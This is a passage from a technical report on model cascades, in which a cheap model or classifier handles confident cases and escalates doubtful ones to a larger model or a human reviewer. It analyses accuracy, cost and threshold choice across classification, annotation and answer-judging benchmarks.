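| D | 690 | 150 | 84% | 75% |
| E | 630 | 210 | 84% | 81% |
| F | 590 | 250 | 84% | 85% |

D is nine points more accurate than the first model overall but no better on the hard questions. A company that escalates to D pays for 300 extra answers and gets no more correct answers. The cascade with F is more accurate than F alone because the first model gets ten more of the kept questions right than F does.

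If the second model were as accurate on the 300 escalated questions as it is overall (84%), it would get 252 of them right, and all three cascades would score 85.2%. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, checked this assumption on search queries from photo-management software, where the models had to extract details such as the camera and lens. The larger model's F1 score was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries, so the assumption was nearly right there. Kotte warns that it can fail when the queries that are hard for the small model are also hard for the large one.

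### Cascades of decision models

Rafe and Das chose each cascade's threshold on data they did not use for scoring. Costs in the table are relative to using the second model for every question. Gemma-4-31B gave stated probabilities.

| Benchmark | First model → second model | Escalated | First alone | Second alone | Cascade | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150 | this-that-model-1.0 → Jev | 25% | 0.863 | 0.913 | 0.927 | 0.43 |
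| CLINC-150 | this-that-model-1.0 → Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 0.863 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.37 |
| CLINC-150 | Kev-9B → Jev | 56% | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 1.08 |
| CLINC-150 | Jev → Gemma-4-31B | 26% | 0.913 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.64 |
| Typed-decisions | Jev → Gemma-4-31B | 39% | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.52 |
| Typed-decisions | Nimble-9B → Jev | 86% | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 7.55 |

In the first row, escalating about 150 requests to Jev produced 38 more right answers. Jev was therefore about 25 percentage points more accurate than the first model on those requests, compared with five points overall. The cascade also got eight more requests right than Jev alone, but that could be chance (95% confidence interval for the gain −0.7 to 2.8 points). The saving is clearer, since the cascade cost less than half as much as Jev alone. However, the first model had been trained on CLINC-150, and Kev-9B, which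 had not, saved nothing.

Ignoring differences in question length, the cost of a cascade relative to using the second model alone is the first model's price divided by the second's, plus the share of questions escalated. Nimble-9B costs almost seven times as much per decision as Jev, so no threshold could make it economical to use Nimble-9B before Jev. Using Jev before Gemma-4-31B on CLINC-150 costs $0.186 per thousand requests, which saves money if the company would otherwise have used Gemma alone ($0.289) but not if it would have used Jev alone ($0.110).

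Of the cascades Rafe and Das tested, only two beat their better model alone by more than chance could explain. Both combined weak models and still scored below Jev alone. The CLINC-150 figures exclude requests that fit none of the 150 intents. These cascades cannot reject such requests, so they would send each one to a handler anyway.

### Social-science labels

Larger price differences make cascades more attractive. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 tasks, such as labelling hate speech, political stance and persuasion. They preregistered their analysis plan and used three tasks as a pilot. Jev did worse than the best language model on 14 of the other 15 tasks, with a median gap of 11.6 macro-F1 points, but its median cost was 44 times lower. Sending Jev's low-confidence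 items to a language model matched or beat using that model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost.

The saving depends on the second model's price here too. Rafe and Das cite two of these cascades. One kept most of a frontier model's accuracy at 56% of its cost. The other used an open model with a strict threshold and cost 13% more than the open model alone.

A cascade also works only if the first model gives low confidence to its wrong answers. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would be at least 85% accurate on the median task, but they were 81.5% accurate. On empathy in peer-support conversations, only 38.3% of these confident answers were right, hardly more than the base rate of 37.1%. A stricter threshold would send more of them to a language model, but none of the 19 language models scored above 31.4 macro-F1 on this task, and random guessing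 scores 33.3. A classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 71.6 in earlier work, so it would be a better second stage.

### Judging other models' answers

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a cascade to decide which of two answers is better. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the probabilities. If the confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. Li and colleagues chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others.

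| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, hard reasoning, mathematics and code (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| Both | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |

Rafe and Das cite a less favourable result, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, in which the cascade kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy at 56.8% of its fee. The combined figures mostly reflect RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs. A company with questions like JudgeBench's would save only a third of the fee.

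GPT-6 was also less accurate on the escalated cases. It was right on 90.0% of all 4,850 judgments, which also included checks of factual answers. On the 23% of cases where Jev's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. Escalating those cases therefore raises overall accuracy by about 1.7 points (23% of the 7.3-point difference). A forecast based on GPT-6's overall accuracy would have put the gain at about 5 points.

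The same procedure also chose a poor threshold once, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model. It chose 0.7, and the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from that benchmark. Li and colleagues then tried a safer rule that accepts a threshold only if, at a 95% confidence bound, the loss of accuracy is at most two points. With about 100 labels from the user's own task, this rule cut the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on 570 new pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

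Escalating an answer to a second model does not correct an error if the second model makes it too. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. Confident errors seem to be more widely shared. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models judged a sample of cases that Jev had got wrong with high confidence, and 242 of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's answer. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. A person on Li and colleagues' team checked 26 factual answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had misjudged according to the labels, and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them.

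### Human reviewers

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied when a content-moderation system should pass a language model's decision to a person. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the decision was right from the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from lost customers. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so with calibrated probabilities, escalating a decision would lower the expected cost only if its probability of being right was below 0.36.

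They report that the cost with GPT-4o mini on English texts fell from $127 without review to $38. But their formula double-counts each error that a reviewer catches. It leaves the error out of the accepted errors, then also subtracts its cost. If a system escalated only the 150 wrong decisions in the test, the formula would give a cost of about −$46, a saving of $173 on errors that cost only $127.

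The published F1 scores imply that the classifier escalated 105 of the 150 wrong decisions and 43 right ones. Counting each error once gives a total of about $118, so the saving is about $9 instead of $89. The classifier still did much better than the best simple confidence measure, which escalated 331 decisions and would cost about $207 when counted the same way.

Even the $9 saving depends on reviewers catching every error they see. If they missed one in ten of the 105 errors, the saving would disappear. Bachar and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers are right, though they acknowledge that costs vary with a reviewer's expertise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the recorded human decision as the truth in their tests, so the reviewer can't be wrong.

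People make mistakes, and a program sends them the doubtful cases. In the HotpotQA study by Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, people made mistakes when judging answers. The person who checked the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed could not settle 11 of them.

The cost rule can include these mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability $r$, an escalation costs $L+rW$ on average, and the threshold becomes

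$$1-\frac{L}{W}-r.$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the escalation threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65 when the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and to 0.45 when the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on escalated cases, since a reviewer who does well on a random sample may do much worse on the hard ones. The cascade identity also applies to people, so escalating to a reviewer who is no more accurate than the model on these cases costs money without improving accuracy.

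The error rate also depends on how many escalated cases staff can review. Suppose a threshold of 0.75 escalates 2,500 of 10,000 requests a day, but the company's staff can review only 1,000. If the program accepts the other 1,500 answers and 35% of them are wrong, they add 525 errors. With 5% errors among the 7,500 answers above the threshold, the error rate among all accepted answers doubles to 10%. Any limit the company had guaranteed for answers above the threshold does not cover the extra 1,500. Making staff work faster might clear the queue but could also raise their error rate. An evaluation should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases at the speed they would have to work, and count the cases they cannot get to.
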